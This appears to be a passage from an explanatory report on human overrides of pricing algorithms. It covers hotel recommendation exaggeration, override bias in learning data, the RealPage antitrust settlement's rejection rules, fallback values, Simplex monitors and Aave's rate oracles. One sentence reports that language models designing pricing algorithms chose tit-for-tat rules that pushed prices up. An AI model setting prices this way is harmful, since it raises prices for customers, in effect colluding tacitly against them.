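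Full delegation also failed because some sellers undercut their opponent's algorithm. In 44 of 127 markets where only one seller had delegated, the other charged 3 against the algorithm's 4, then charged 1 for a round to end the algorithm's punishment, and started again. A seller who keeps this up earns 180 and 30 in alternate rounds, an average of 105, which is less than the 120 from always charging 4. The seller with the algorithm averages only 15, so sellers who were undercut this way had little reason to delegate again. Normann and colleagues conclude that many participants cared more about beating their opponent than about their own profit.

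The overrides therefore cost the sellers money and saved customers money, so a competition authority would welcome them even though a company's pricing director would call them a failure. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) gives a related reason to keep people involved. When language models with reasoning abilities designed pricing algorithms on their own, they chose high starting prices and a tit-for-tat rule, which matches a competitor's price. Prices rose about as high as in the highest-priced condition of the experiment with people. However, offering people tit-for-tat as the only ready-made algorithm also raised prices, so human control gives customers limited protection if the software company decides which algorithms people can choose.

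### Why hotel software exaggerates its advice

When software only recommends a price, its designer has to consider whether anyone will act on the recommendation. In *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023) studied this in nine hotels of about 50 rooms each, most of them at resorts, using nearly six million daily observations of recommended and actual prices over about 14 months.

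The software changed its recommendation for a given room and arrival date about once a week, but managers changed the price only about once every 35 days. The chance that a manager would act on a given day was above 11% if the recommendation had moved by more than 10% since the last change, and below 1% if it had not moved. Managers who acted copied the recommendation exactly in about 85% of cases. Copying takes one click, while setting a different price means opening another screen and typing it in.

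The software company wants the hotel's price to be right every day because it advertises the extra revenue its customers earn. It also doesn't have to do the manager's work, so it has a reason to exaggerate.

As an invented example, suppose a hotel room is priced at €100, and a price that is wrong by x euros costs the hotel 0.5x² euros over the coming weeks. The manager values the effort of changing the price at €40. If the right price is €108, keeping €100 costs the hotel 0.5 × 8² = €32, so following an honest recommendation of €108 is not worth the effort.

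If the software exaggerates the €8 increase by a factor of 1.2, it recommends €109.60. A manager who trusts this recommendation expects to gain 0.5 × 9.6² = €46 and copies the price. The price is then €1.60 too high, which costs the hotel only €1.28. The hotel's profit still rises by about €31, but the manager has put in €40 worth of effort to get it.

Managers can learn to expect this and divide every recommended change by 1.2. But then the software can't simply go back to making accurate recommendations. Suppose the right price is €110.

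| Recommendation | What the manager believes is right | Expected gain from copying | What the manager does | Hotel's loss from the wrong price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €110 (honest) | €108.33 | €33 | Keeps €100 | €50 |
| €112 (exaggerated) | €110 | €48 | Copies €112 | €2 |

The manager mistakes the unexaggerated €110 for an exaggeration of €108.33 and decides that the change is not worth €40. So the exaggeration continues even though it no longer fools anyone, and the hotel charges €112 when €110 would be better.

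In the real data, when managers typed in their own price, a 1% change in the recommendation went with a change of only 0.72% in the manager's price. If this gap came entirely from managers correcting for exaggeration, the exaggeration factor would be 1/0.72, or about 1.39. Garcia and colleagues put it at 1.2, because managers mostly bother to set their own price when they disagree with the advice anyway. Their estimates for single hotels range from 1.05 to 1.5. They inferred these numbers from the managers' behaviour without access to the algorithm, so part of the gap could also reflect managers giving the advice too little weight.

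According to their model, the existing arrangement reduced the hotels' losses from wrong prices by only 1% to 2% compared with never changing prices at all. Letting the software set prices directly would reduce those losses by 4% to 36%, depending on the hotel. About 80% of the gain would come from changing prices more often, and 10% from ending the exaggeration. The managers could obtain precise information about the right price, but they used it so rarely that the hotels would lose little by giving it up. These figures come from simulations, and no hotel in the study tried full delegation.

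Garcia and colleagues mention that some pricing companies already sell software that changes prices automatically within an agreed range and needs approval only outside it. This saves most of the effort and leaves managers to judge the unusual prices, where their knowledge is likely to be more useful.

### What a model learns from an overridden price

Many pricing models keep learning from sales, so an override affects later recommendations as well as the current price. CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026), a consultancy's summary of a paper by Maxime Cohen and three co-authors, reports that people and an algorithm together can do better than either alone. This requires human judgement that differs enough from the algorithm's to improve what the algorithm learns, but is not so biased that it cancels out the algorithm's advantages. Early overrides help by improving the data, and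 later ones help mainly when they correct errors.

The earlier boots example, again with invented figures, shows why both conditions matter. In a normal week, the shop sells 260 − p pairs at a price of p euros. In a weak week, it sells 40 fewer at the same price. Each pair costs the shop €60. The model cannot tell weak weeks from normal ones and always charges €160, the most profitable price in a normal week. A manager can tell them apart and cuts the price to €130 when demand is weak.

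The records then show 100 pairs sold at €160 and 90 pairs at €130. A model that draws a line through these points will conclude that lower prices reduce sales. The error follows a standard formula:

estimated effect of price = true effect + cov(price, hidden demand) / var(price)

Here cov is the covariance, which measures how much two quantities vary together, and var is the variance. The true effect is −1, because each extra euro loses one sale. But the price is €30 lower exactly when hidden demand is 40 pairs lower, so the second term is 40/30. The estimate is −1 + 1.33 = +0.33, as if each extra euro gained a third of a sale. If the model acts on this estimate, it will keep raising the price until it reaches a limit, and the manager will have to override it more and more.

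The manager's overrides were sensible, but they biased the data. If the manager had cut the price in weeks chosen independently of demand, the second term would be zero and the overrides would have helped the model estimate the effect of price. A model that always charges €160 produces no data on sales at other prices. If sales vary randomly by about 10 pairs a week, nine weeks at €160 and one at €130 are enough to estimate the effect of price with a standard error of about 0.35 pairs per euro. Such an experiment is most useful early, when the model has little other data.

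It helps if managers record their reasons, because the model can then identify weak weeks and compare them with each other. But if the manager cuts the price in every weak week, there are no weak weeks at €160 to compare with.

Miroshnichenko (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Contextual Bandits for Short-Term Rental Dynamic Pricing*, is more optimistic about data that people have shaped and calls human oversight a statistical asset. He considers holiday-rental software that learns from bookings but needs a person to approve each price. Under this condition, he argues, a landlord's old price records are as good a starting point as data the software collects itself, which would save weeks or months of learning. He tested the method on 1,461 nightly pricing records from two rooms. But the old prices came from a fixed rule, which charges the same price whenever conditions are the same, so the records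 contain little direct evidence of what a different price would have earned.

Managers' delays can supply some of this evidence. *Demand Estimation Using Managerial Responses to Automated Price Recommendations* uses the time hotel managers take to adopt a new price. If demand and the recommendation change on Monday but the manager updates the price on Thursday, the days in between show how the old price performs under the new conditions. The delays are not entirely random, because managers react sooner to large changes. The researchers confirmed their main estimates with difference-in-differences, which uses the same delays but compares changes over time between groups. These second estimates were noisier and were consistent only when the researchers pooled data from all hotels.

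People can also contribute their knowledge before the model sets a price. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (Chen, Hu and Li, 2022) studies a system in which an analyst draws on such knowledge to set a guardrail on the algorithm's decisions. The guardrail leaves a clear record of when it applied, whereas managers often don't record their reasons for individual overrides.

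### Holding back some overrides at random

A decision log can record both the model's price and the manager's, but customers see only one of them. In a weak week, the log for the boots would contain a proposal of €160, an override to €130 and sales of 90 pairs. No one knows how many pairs the shop would have sold at €160.

It is tempting to compare these weeks with weeks when nobody intervened.

| Week | Price | Pairs sold | Profit | In an ordinary log? |
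|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal week, no override | €160 | 100 | €10,000 | Yes |
| Weak week, with override | €130 | 90 | €6,300 | Yes |
| Weak week, override held back | €160 | 60 | €6,000 | No |

The override earned €300, because the alternative was a weak week at €160. The first two rows make it look like a €3,700 loss. The same mistake can make bad overrides look good if managers mostly intervene on products that are about to sell well anyway.

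To get the third row, the company can hold back a random share of the overrides and leave the model's price in force. Because the selection is random, products with the manager's price and products with the model's price have similar demand on average, and the difference in their profits measures what the overrides are worth. The held-back overrides also give the model data on how its price performs in conditions where a manager would normally have changed it.

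The number of overrides a company needs depends on how much profits vary. If the standard deviation is s and the company holds back a share h of n overrides, the standard error of the difference is

s × √(1/(hn) + 1/((1 − h)n))

Suppose weekly profits have a standard deviation of €3,000 across products, and the company wants to detect an effect of €300 with a standard error of €150. If it blocks half of the overrides, it needs 1,600 overrides in total and blocks 800. If it blocks a fifth, it needs 2,500 but blocks only 500. Blocking the smaller share takes longer but loses fewer good overrides. Similar products need to go into the same group, as at Zalando, which raises the numbers further.

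Some overrides should be exempt from the draw, such as those that correct an obvious fault or an illegal price. The company has to define these exemptions beforehand, because if managers can exempt whatever they feel sure about, the experiment will measure only the overrides they doubted. Managers who notice that some of their discounts disappear may also start to ask for larger ones, which is presumably why Zalando did not tell them.

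Randomized testing of overrides suits shops better than lending protocols. Zalando has hundreds of thousands of prices to divide into groups, while an interest rate applies to every borrower in a market at once. Nobody would want to decide at random whether to make a correction like the one that ended Aave's faulty liquidations in March 2026.

### Override rates as a warning sign

Counting overrides takes much less work than experimenting with them. In a 2011 letter on model risk known as SR 11-7, US bank supervisors advised banks to track overrides and look into the reasons for them. They said a model probably needed revision if people overrode it often or if their overrides consistently improved on it.

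On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced that letter with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which they expect to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes the FDIC, one of the three agencies, as saying that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism". Tracking overrides is therefore good practice for a bank, but examiners will not enforce it. According to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026), the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI. It would therefore cover a conventional statistical model that sets loan rates but not a language model that does the same job.

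The retail studies show that the override rate can be misleading by itself. Zara's managers at times ignored more than half of the recommendations, and IESE mentions an electronics company whose managers ignored more than 80%. The 2011 test would have led both companies to suspect their software, but at Zara the managers' reports and workload were a large part of the problem. A low override rate doesn't prove that a model is good either, since people may lack the time to disagree, like the hotel managers, or the software may make disagreement awkward, as landlords complained in the RealPage case.

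The override rate is more useful alongside an estimate of what the overrides are worth. A company can get that estimate by not applying some of them.

| Override rate | Overrides improve results | Overrides worsen results |
|---|---|---|
| High | The model lacks information or a limit is too tight | People follow a habit or a different goal |
| Low | People know something useful but rarely act on it | Few people intervene, and the model does better without them |

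A company also has to decide whether to count overrides by number of prices or by revenue. At Zalando, the overrides' share of revenue was about twice their share of prices, so counting prices understates how much of the business they affect. Zalando's managers can only lower prices, so the override rate also gives no information about products that the algorithm prices too low.

A sudden change in the override rate is often easier to interpret than the rate itself. If managers normally override 50 of 1,000 prices a week and decide on each price independently, the number will fall between about 36 and 64 in most weeks. A jump to 80 just after a software update would be a good reason to examine the update. But managers often change the prices of whole groups of products together, so a single decision about winter coats could produce the same jump.

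## The RealPage case and the right to reject a recommended rent

In August 2024 the US government sued RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. The government's main complaint was that the software used competing landlords' confidential data, but it also accused RealPage of making the recommendations hard to reject. The settlement, which a federal court approved in May 2026, therefore contains detailed rules on what the software may do when a landlord wants to reject a recommended rent.

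### From lease data to a recommended rent

The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains the settlement, describes three RealPage products. AI Revenue Management (AIRM) and the older YieldStar used data that RealPage collected from many landlords, such as signed leases, rental applications and renewal offers. Lease Rent Options used figures that each landlord entered. AIRM calculates its prices with statistical models and fixed rules, not a language model.

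One of AIRM's models predicts how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for an apartment in a given building. Two others predict how likely current tenants are to renew, one before the landlord has approved a renewal offer and one after. The software uses these predictions and other inputs to estimate supply and demand in the building. It also uses a target number of leases, and a lower target would normally lead to a higher rent. It then recommends a rent for each floor plan (a group of similarly sized apartments with the same number of bedrooms) and calculates prices for individual apartments.

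Rules that RealPage called guardrails could change the recommended rent. One, a step limit, restricted how far the recommendation could move from the previous day's. Another raised the recommendation once a floor plan had reached its target occupancy. The software also had a price range, with a minimum and maximum based on other buildings' rents.

A landlord's staff could accept the recommended rent, reject it or enter a different one. Cortland, a landlord with more than 80,000 apartments, reviewed YieldStar's recommendations daily, according to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) on that company. Landlords could also turn on auto-accept and set conditions such as a maximum increase.

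### The allegations and RealPage's answer

The government accused RealPage and six landlords of illegally sharing confidential data and of agreeing to use software that aligned their rents. It also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for such software.

The complaint did not dispute that landlords could refuse a recommendation. But it alleged that RealPage made refusing difficult and time-consuming and encouraged landlords to use auto-accept instead, according to a summary by the American Antitrust Institute (2026), a non-profit that promotes competition. As an invented example, suppose a manager can accept 60 recommendations with one click but needs ten minutes to justify each rejection. If 12 of the rents look wrong, rejecting them all takes two hours. The manager will probably reject only the worst few, and the rest will look like agreement in the records.

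The government also alleged that the guardrails tended to push rents above the competitive level. According to the complaint, the software had a "hard floor", below which it did not recommend rents, and a "soft ceiling", which its recommendations could exceed.

No court has ruled on whether these allegations are true. RealPage asked the court to dismiss the case, and the government opposed this in February 2025, according to the Department of Justice's list of filings, *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. RealPage, Inc*. RealPage then settled without a trial or an admission of wrongdoing. It is still contesting claims by several states. The company argues that the federal settlement has made those claims moot, and the states have asked the court to reject that argument, according to Monterose's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* (2026).

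Supporters of pricing software also argue that it helps landlords react faster to the market, including by cutting rents. The American Antitrust Institute, although critical of RealPage, cites a 2024 study by Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim, which found that when demand was weak, rents fell sooner in places where many landlords used such software. A tight limit on decreases would reduce that benefit.

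### How a tighter limit on decreases raises rents

An uneven step limit can raise the average rent even if the recommendations are right on average. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the right rent for an apartment is always $2,000, but each week the software's recommendation before the step limit is applied is equally likely to be $1,900 or $2,100. The software then applies the limit, and the landlord accepts every resulting recommendation.

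If the rent can rise or fall by at most $50 a week, it spends equal time at each of five levels, and the errors cancel out. In a second case, it can rise by $100 but fall by only $50.

| Rent | Share of weeks with limits of +$50 and −$50 | Share of weeks with limits of +$100 and −$50 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,900 | 20% | 8% |
| $1,950 | 20% | 8% |
| $2,000 | 20% | 17% |
| $2,050 | 20% | 25% |
| $2,100 | 20% | 42% |
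| **Average rent** | **$2,000** | **$2,042** |

A mistaken $100 increase now takes effect in one week but takes at least two weeks to reverse. The average rent is $500 a year higher, although the model's recommendations are the same in both cases.

A hard floor with a soft ceiling similarly raises the average recommended rent. If the software is equally likely to recommend $1,700, $2,000 or $2,300, the average is $2,000. A floor of $1,800 raises the lowest recommendation to that amount, and if nothing lowers the highest, the average rises to $2,033.

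A single landlord with such limits might lose money because tenants could rent a cheaper apartment nearby. If competing buildings use the same software with the same limits, tenants have fewer cheaper alternatives, which is why a technical setting could matter in an antitrust case.

### The judgment's rules on override

The Department of Justice filed its *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) on 24 November, and it addresses these features one by one. RealPage had to change its products within 180 days of the court entering an accompanying order. If the court entered that order on the day of filing, the deadline was 23 May 2026.

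Paragraph II.G defines auto-accept as a feature that, once a user enables it, automatically accepts or implements a recommended price that satisfies a set of pricing parameters. Under paragraph V.A.1, RealPage may offer it only if users set those parameters individually, including the largest increase or decrease. If a landlord sets both limits at 3% and the rent is $2,000, a recommendation of $2,050 takes effect automatically, but one of $2,080 does not. The landlord can still set limits so wide that recommendations take effect without review.

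Paragraph V.A.2 covers the step limit, which the judgment calls the governor guardrail. The limit's upper and lower bounds must be symmetrical, and the user must be able to choose the percentage. Equal percentages favour tenants slightly, since a 5% increase followed by a 5% decrease turns a $2,000 rent into $1,995.

The judgment defines this limit relative to the previous day's recommendation, not the rent in force. Suppose the software recommends $2,100, the manager overrides this with $2,000, and the limit is 3%. The next day's recommendation can be no lower than $2,037, even if the manager was right. A landlord who wants the software to take account of overrides would need the limit to start from the rent the manager set.

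The clause also requires symmetry only for the governor. A landlord could apparently set auto-accept to approve increases of up to 5% but decreases of only up to 1%. Larger cuts would then wait for a person to review them, and if that person is slow, rents drift upwards as in the example above. The Department of Justice's summary of the settlement describes the rule more broadly, as covering any limit on increases and decreases, so the Department may read the clause differently.

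Under Paragraph V.B, users must be able to let recommendations go below the price floor to the same extent that they go above the ceiling. With a floor of $1,800, a ceiling of $2,200 and a 5% allowance, recommendations could run from $1,710 to $2,310. Other clauses bar the software from lowering the target number of leases, except for rounding. They also bar it from using other buildings' data when it raises the rent of a floor plan that has reached its target.

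Paragraph V.A.5 is the clearest protection for users who disagree with a recommended rent. It bars RealPage from offering a product that "prohibits, disincentivizes, or impedes in any way" a user's ability to reject or override a recommendation. The wording is broad enough that requiring users to explain an override or go through an extra approval screen might violate it.

The paragraph has one exception, which lets landlords use the software to record their decisions to reject or override a recommended rent. These records can help a landlord find out whether the overrides were good decisions. But a landlord's head office could also use them to pressure building managers who disagree too often, since the paragraph restricts RealPage's products, not how landlords treat their own staff.

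Under paragraph V.C, RealPage may not require landlords to accept recommendations or reward them for doing so. It also may not reward its own employees for getting landlords to accept. Without the ban on employee rewards, RealPage could have left the software neutral and paid its advisers to argue with anyone who rejected a rent. Paragraph V.C had no 180-day grace period.

### Approval and the monitor

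Dixon (2026) reported on 19 May that a federal judge had approved the settlement (*NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The judgment lasts seven years, but the government can end it after four if it considers the judgment no longer necessary.

The government selects a monitor, the court approves the choice, and RealPage pays. The monitor serves for three years, and the government can extend the term by up to 18 months. The monitor may interview employees, inspect the software's code and obtain documents on how RealPage trains its models. RealPage's own compliance officer must also audit the product features regularly, and its general counsel must certify each year, under penalty of perjury, that the company has followed the rules.

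The monitor should be able to tell whether a step limit is symmetrical by inspecting the code. To tell whether rejecting a rent is still a nuisance, the monitor would also need to know how long it takes landlords' staff. RealPage's records might help with this, but the judgment does not specifically require anyone to measure it.

There appears to be no public account of what the monitor has done. Even if the court appointed a monitor on 19 May and everyone used the full time allowed for the work plan, the first report would not be due until the beginning of 2027. The public may not see that report, because the judgment keeps the monitor's reports confidential except in legal proceedings or where the law otherwise requires disclosure.

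### The landlords' settlements

Landlords have also settled. In January 2025, Cortland agreed to replace YieldStar with software it developed itself, and to let the government inspect the code and the pseudocode, a plain-language description of the program's steps. With both, an inspector can check whether the program does what Cortland says. If Cortland returns to another company's software, it may not choose a product that sets a rent floor or limits decreases on the basis of competitors' rents.

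The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) for LivCor, another landlord, has a different rule for software from outside companies. It allows a floor or a limit on decreases only if LivCor selects the number by hand and does not base it on other owners' confidential data. It also bans software that requires or pays LivCor to accept a recommendation. Alternatively, LivCor may use any product that complies with the RealPage judgment.

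Greystar, one of the largest US landlords, agreed to pay several states $7 million and to stop using RealPage to set rents, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*. Renters also sued RealPage and about 50 apartment owners and operators. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reports that a court in Tennessee approved the settlements in October 2026. These payments resolve price-fixing claims, so they do not measure the harm from any particular guardrail or from the effort of rejecting a recommended rent.

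### Rents that landlords reject but still follow

The American Antitrust Institute doubts that a better right to reject will be enough. In its example, RealPage recommends a 20% increase to every landlord in a market. Each landlord expects the others to have received similar advice and decides that a 10% increase is safe. They have all overridden the software, and RealPage has used no confidential data, but rents are still 10% higher.

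In this example the acceptance rate is zero, so the institute considers the gap between the recommended rent and the final rent a better measure of the software's influence. But the gap will also be small if landlords would have chosen nearly the same rent without advice. To distinguish influence from coincidence, a researcher would have to withhold the recommendation from some managers and compare the rents they set with those set by managers who saw it.

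The institute also objects that landlords may still enter confidential data about their competitors, which the software can use to recommend rents. This seems to be a gap in the judgment. The institute also claims that RealPage may train its models on this data, but paragraph IV.A.3 forbids this. It asked for an expert monitor, and for the government to keep watching rents in the affected cities and reopen the case if they stay too high.

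The Department of Justice replied to eight comments in its *Response to Public Comments* (2026) and stood by the settlement. It told the court that the agreement fully resolved the issues, according to Perlman's *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (2026). It had earlier explained that landlords would decide more independently if they set their own limits and the software stopped using competitors' confidential data. This explanation addresses the complaint about shared data better than it addresses the institute's example, in which every landlord is free to reject the advice and rents rise anyway.

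The court's approval does not settle this disagreement, because a judge reviewing such a settlement decides only whether it is "within the reaches of the public interest", not whether it is the best available remedy.

It will also be hard to tell from later rents whether the override rules worked. If rejecting a recommended rent becomes easier, landlords might undercut each other, as sellers did in the pricing experiment described earlier. But RealPage had to change its use of competitors' data and its rules on rejection within the same few months, so either change could explain a fall in rents.

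## Fallback values when the model is silent, paused or switched off

A landlord still has to charge some rent after rejecting the software's recommendation or when the software has crashed. Someone can choose this fallback value in advance. If no one does, the system usually keeps the value that was in force when the model stopped.

### Choosing a fallback

Keeping the last value causes no sudden jump and needs no extra code. It is safe while conditions stay close to those the model set it for, for example if a hotel's software fails overnight in the low season. But models often stop because of a shock, such as when a surge of traffic overloads the data feed or staff pause the software because the market looks strange. The last value was then set for the calmer conditions before the shock.

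If a ride-hailing model fails at 17:10, just before a storm, the price stays at its normal level while three passengers compete for every car, and most get no ride. If it fails at 20:00, when prices are three times the normal level, passengers still pay triple the next morning, when the streets are empty.

A fixed default, such as a shop's list price, is easy to check in advance, but it goes out of date and may differ sharply from the price it replaces. A simpler rule keeps adjusting to the market, though it may rely on the same faulty data as the model. A person can consider news that isn't fed into any program, but only if someone with the authority to act is available.

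Aave's main market for WETH, a token that represents one ether, shows how far apart these choices can be. According to LlamaRisk's *Retro*, Chaos Labs' oracle left slope2, the steep part of the interest curve, at 6.73% for 71 hours in February 2026. During that time one depositor withdrew about $139 million. By 02:00 UTC on Sunday, 15 February, borrowers had taken 99.85% of the pool. The kink was at 94% and slope1 was 2.45%, so other values of slope2 would have produced these rates:

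| Fallback | Slope2 | Borrowing rate |
|---|---|---|
| Last value | 6.73% | 9.01% |
| The oracle's recommended starting value | 8% | 10.25% |
| Simple rule that adds 4 points every 8 hours above the kink | 14.73% | 16.81% |
| Fixed value from before the oracle | 20% | 21.95% |

The last value gave borrowers the weakest reason to repay.

The oracle had not crashed, though. Chaos Labs replied that its algorithm had deliberately slowed the increase in rates. Many borrowers had pledged staked ether, staking yields were falling, and the queue to stake was more than 60 days long. A jump in rates might have made these borrowers unwind their loans all at once and reduced the value of their collateral. Chaos Labs also pointed out that the pool recovered without bad debt.

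A cautious fallback value is hard to define because people disagree about what is cautious. A rate of 22% looks cautious to a depositor who wants to withdraw, but dangerous to someone worried about forced sales. An operator has to decide whom the fallback should protect before choosing the value.

### When to switch

Missing data is the simplest trigger for a fallback, but an outsider cannot tell from silence alone whether a model has stopped working or has no update to publish. Earlier that February, the same oracle had published nothing for 97 hours. Chaos Labs explained that its software did not submit very small changes.

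A heartbeat distinguishes a model that has stopped from one whose output hasn't changed. The model sends a message at every interval, even if only to confirm the current value, and a separate timer triggers the fallback when messages stop. If the model sends one message an hour and 1% are lost, a timer that reacts to a single missing message will cause about 88 false alarms a year. Waiting for three missing messages in a row reduces this to about one a century if losses are independent, but real outages tend to last several hours, so false alarms will probably be more frequent.

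The timer also has to check the age of the inputs. A model can send new proposals based on old data, and a system can combine a current price with an outdated number, like the stale exchange ratio that led to Aave's faulty liquidations in March 2026.

A failed check is a less certain reason to switch to the fallback value. Several rejections in a row, or one absurd proposal, are better grounds than a single ordinary rejection. People should also be able to halt the model for reasons that no check covers, such as news of a theft.

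### Timeouts that refuse and timeouts that approve

A proposal that needs human approval also needs a rule for when nobody answers. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) describes a design for AI agents in which silence means refusal. In one example, when an agent proposes an order worth €50,000 or more, the program holds it for up to 600 seconds so that a manager can approve, refuse or change it. A changed order has to pass the automatic checks again. If the manager doesn't answer in time, the program refuses the order. If silence meant approval, orders would go through without human review whenever the reviewers were too busy to answer.

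Besanson uses queueing theory to connect the time limit to the number of reviewers. With one reviewer, who can decide μ cases an hour, and λ cases arriving at random each hour, the average wait is

average wait = (λ/μ) / (μ − λ)

If the reviewer can decide 10 orders an hour and 5 arrive, the average wait is 6 minutes. If 8 arrive, the average wait is 24 minutes, well over the limit, and many orders will expire before anyone reads them. The company then has to add reviewers or block some kinds of order outright.

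For a parameter, though, refusing a change when the timeout expires keeps the last value in force as the fallback, with the weaknesses described above.

Letting a change take effect without a response can be reasonable if the change reduces risk and is easy to reverse. For example, a lending protocol could let a cut in a deposit cap take effect after an hour unless someone objects, but let a proposal to raise the cap expire if no one responds. A faulty model could still close a market to new deposits this way, but existing depositors would keep their money and the cap could go back up later.

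### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers have studied using simpler rules as fallbacks since the 1990s, when Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture. It combines a complex controller, which performs well but is too complicated to verify, with a simple one that performs worse but can be proven safe. A monitor tracks the system's state and switches to the simple controller before the complex one can put the system in a state from which the simple one could not recover. The monitor can do this without information about how the complex controller makes its decisions. Sha cited the Boeing 777 as an example because its backup flight controller uses control laws from the older 747.

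The proof of safety covers only the states from which the simple controller can recover, so the monitor has to act early enough. For a lending pool that must not run out of money, the condition is

smallest safe reserve = fastest outflow × (time between checks + time the simple rule needs to stop the outflow)

Suppose depositors can withdraw up to $1 million an hour, the monitor checks every hour, and the simple rule needs six hours to attract enough repayments. The monitor then has to switch to the simple rule while at least $7 million is left. If it switches at $3 million, the pool could run dry before enough repayments arrive.

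A real run can be much faster. On 18 April 2026, the money available in Aave's main WETH pool fell from $689 million to $1.5 million in two hours, according to Glassnode's *Anatomy of a Liquidity Freeze*. No interest rate rule could have guaranteed a safe handover at that speed. A rule that needs eight hours to work would have required a reserve of about $2.75 billion.

The simple controller also has to be independent of the parts that may fail. Aave's interest curve works without the oracle, but it was not an independent backup because the oracle controlled slope2, one of the curve's settings. To prepare for the automation, Chaos Labs recommended cutting the fixed slope2 for WETH on the Polygon blockchain from 80% to 8%, and for the dollar token USDC from 40% to 10%. Such low values make sense if software will raise them when money runs short, but if the software stops, they leave the pool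 with a weaker curve than it had before automation. An operator who followed Simplex would have kept the old slopes in reserve and restored them when the oracle stopped.

The system also needs a rule for returning control to the model. If the monitor returns control after one good proposal, an unreliable model can make the rate jump back and forth between two values. The monitor should wait for a series of good proposals, and the model should start from the value in force.

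### Chaos Labs' departure from Aave

Chaos Labs left Aave in April 2026, citing a growing workload, a budget that did not cover its costs, and disagreement about how to manage risk. Aave Labs' founder replied that Chaos Labs had also asked to become the only risk manager, which Aave Labs did not support. If Aave had agreed to such a request earlier, it would have had no second risk manager ready to take over.

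Chaos Labs' transition plan offered 30 days of support but proposed shutting down its oracles for caps, interest rates and bond-like tokens immediately. The oracles published nothing after 8 April. Chaos Labs and BGD Labs handed the keys for manual changes on 17 blockchains to LlamaRisk and Aave Labs. LlamaRisk (2026) reports that its first change was an urgent increase in one deposit cap. LlamaRisk also planned to ask token holders to withdraw the oracles' access to Aave's contracts. This was a sensible precaution because anyone who gained control of the oracles could otherwise use that access.

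LlamaRisk and Aave Labs must both sign every change, so the last value stays if they deadlock. When a forum member asked what would happen if they disagreed, LlamaRisk replied that it makes the recommendations and Aave Labs reviews their technical side and security.

LlamaRisk had seen part of the danger earlier, when Chaos Labs and BGD Labs proposed their new contracts for automated updates, and had asked whether the infrastructure would remain available in the long term. Chaos Labs confirmed that Aave's token holders would control the permissions. That let Aave switch off the software but not run the model without Chaos Labs.

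### The first shock under manual control

The run on WETH came on a Saturday evening, ten days after the oracles' last update. An attacker had forged a message on a bridge, a link between two blockchains, and received 116,500 rsETH, a token that represents staked ether. The attacker pledged most of the tokens on Aave and borrowed ether worth about $190 million. Depositors who feared these loans would never be repaid rushed to withdraw.

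The Aave service providers' *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* (2026) records that people cut the highest possible WETH rate in four smaller markets from between 8.5% and 10.5% to 3% about 21 hours after the attack. About 35 hours after the attack, they also cut the highest possible rate in the main market to 5%, from 8.35% according to the earlier settings that LlamaRisk later listed.

An interest rule would have raised rates instead. The report's only explanation for the cuts is that they kept borrowing rates sustainable. A higher rate would have increased the debts of borrowers with thin margins and might have done little to keep depositors. In one of the report's scenarios, depositors in the main WETH pool would lose 1.54% of their money, and they would need about 26 days of interest at 22% a year to recover the loss.

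The missing oracle probably made little difference to WETH, because it could raise slope2 by only 4 points every eight hours and the pool emptied in two hours. It may have mattered more for USDC. *[ARFC] Improve Liquidity Buffer for USDC on Aave v3 Ethereum Core* reports that the borrowing rate was 13.82%, near its maximum, but 99.87% of the pool was still lent out because depositors immediately withdrew whatever borrowers repaid. The pool had been stuck for four days when Circle, the company behind USDC, proposed raising slope2 from about 10% to 40% at once, according to The Defiant's *Circle Proposes Emergency Rate Changes to Unstick Aave's Frozen USDC Pool*. At its maximum speed, the oracle could have made that increase in 56 hours, but it is uncertain whether it would have, given how slowly Chaos Labs had chosen to raise rates in February.

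The emergency WETH rates lasted about four weeks. When LlamaRisk recommended restoring the old settings on 18 May, borrowers on the Mantle blockchain still had all of the pool's WETH on loan and were paying only 3%. LlamaRisk expected the old maximum of 10.5% to bring in deposits and repayments.

Manual control has been cautious since then. In August, LlamaRisk (2026) was raising slope1 for dollar tokens by 0.1 percentage points at a time and assessing each step before the next. This suits a market that changes over weeks but would be far too slow in a run.

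### SP-BEAM's halt

Sky's rate-setting contract, SP-BEAM, has a pause flag that stops operators from changing rates. ChainSecurity describes a second contract that can set the flag without the usual delay after a vote, though token holders normally still have to vote for the halt first. Token holders can also block updates until a chosen date, creating a pause that ends by itself.

Token holders voted on Sky's *STAR2 Allocation System Updates, Increase GSM Pause Delay* (30 April 2025), which proposed adding a ready-made halt order to Sky's public register of contracts and lengthening the usual delay on changes from 18 to 48 hours. A longer delay gives people more time to spot a bad change but also slows ordinary corrections, which makes a fast halt more valuable.

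The halt leaves every rate unchanged. Suppose an operator mistakenly raises a savings rate from 4% to 8% on deposits of $1 billion. The operator must wait out the 16-hour minimum interval before reversing the change, which costs Sky about $73,000 in extra interest. If token holders halt the module instead, the operator cannot correct the rate, and correcting it through an ordinary vote with a 48-hour delay raises the cost to about $219,000. But if the operator is dishonest, leaving the module running would allow another increase to 12% after 16 hours.

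There is therefore reason to leave the module running after an honest mistake but to halt it if a key is stolen. A halt order that also restored approved rates would remove the need to choose, as long as someone kept those rates up to date.

### Emergency caps on ride prices

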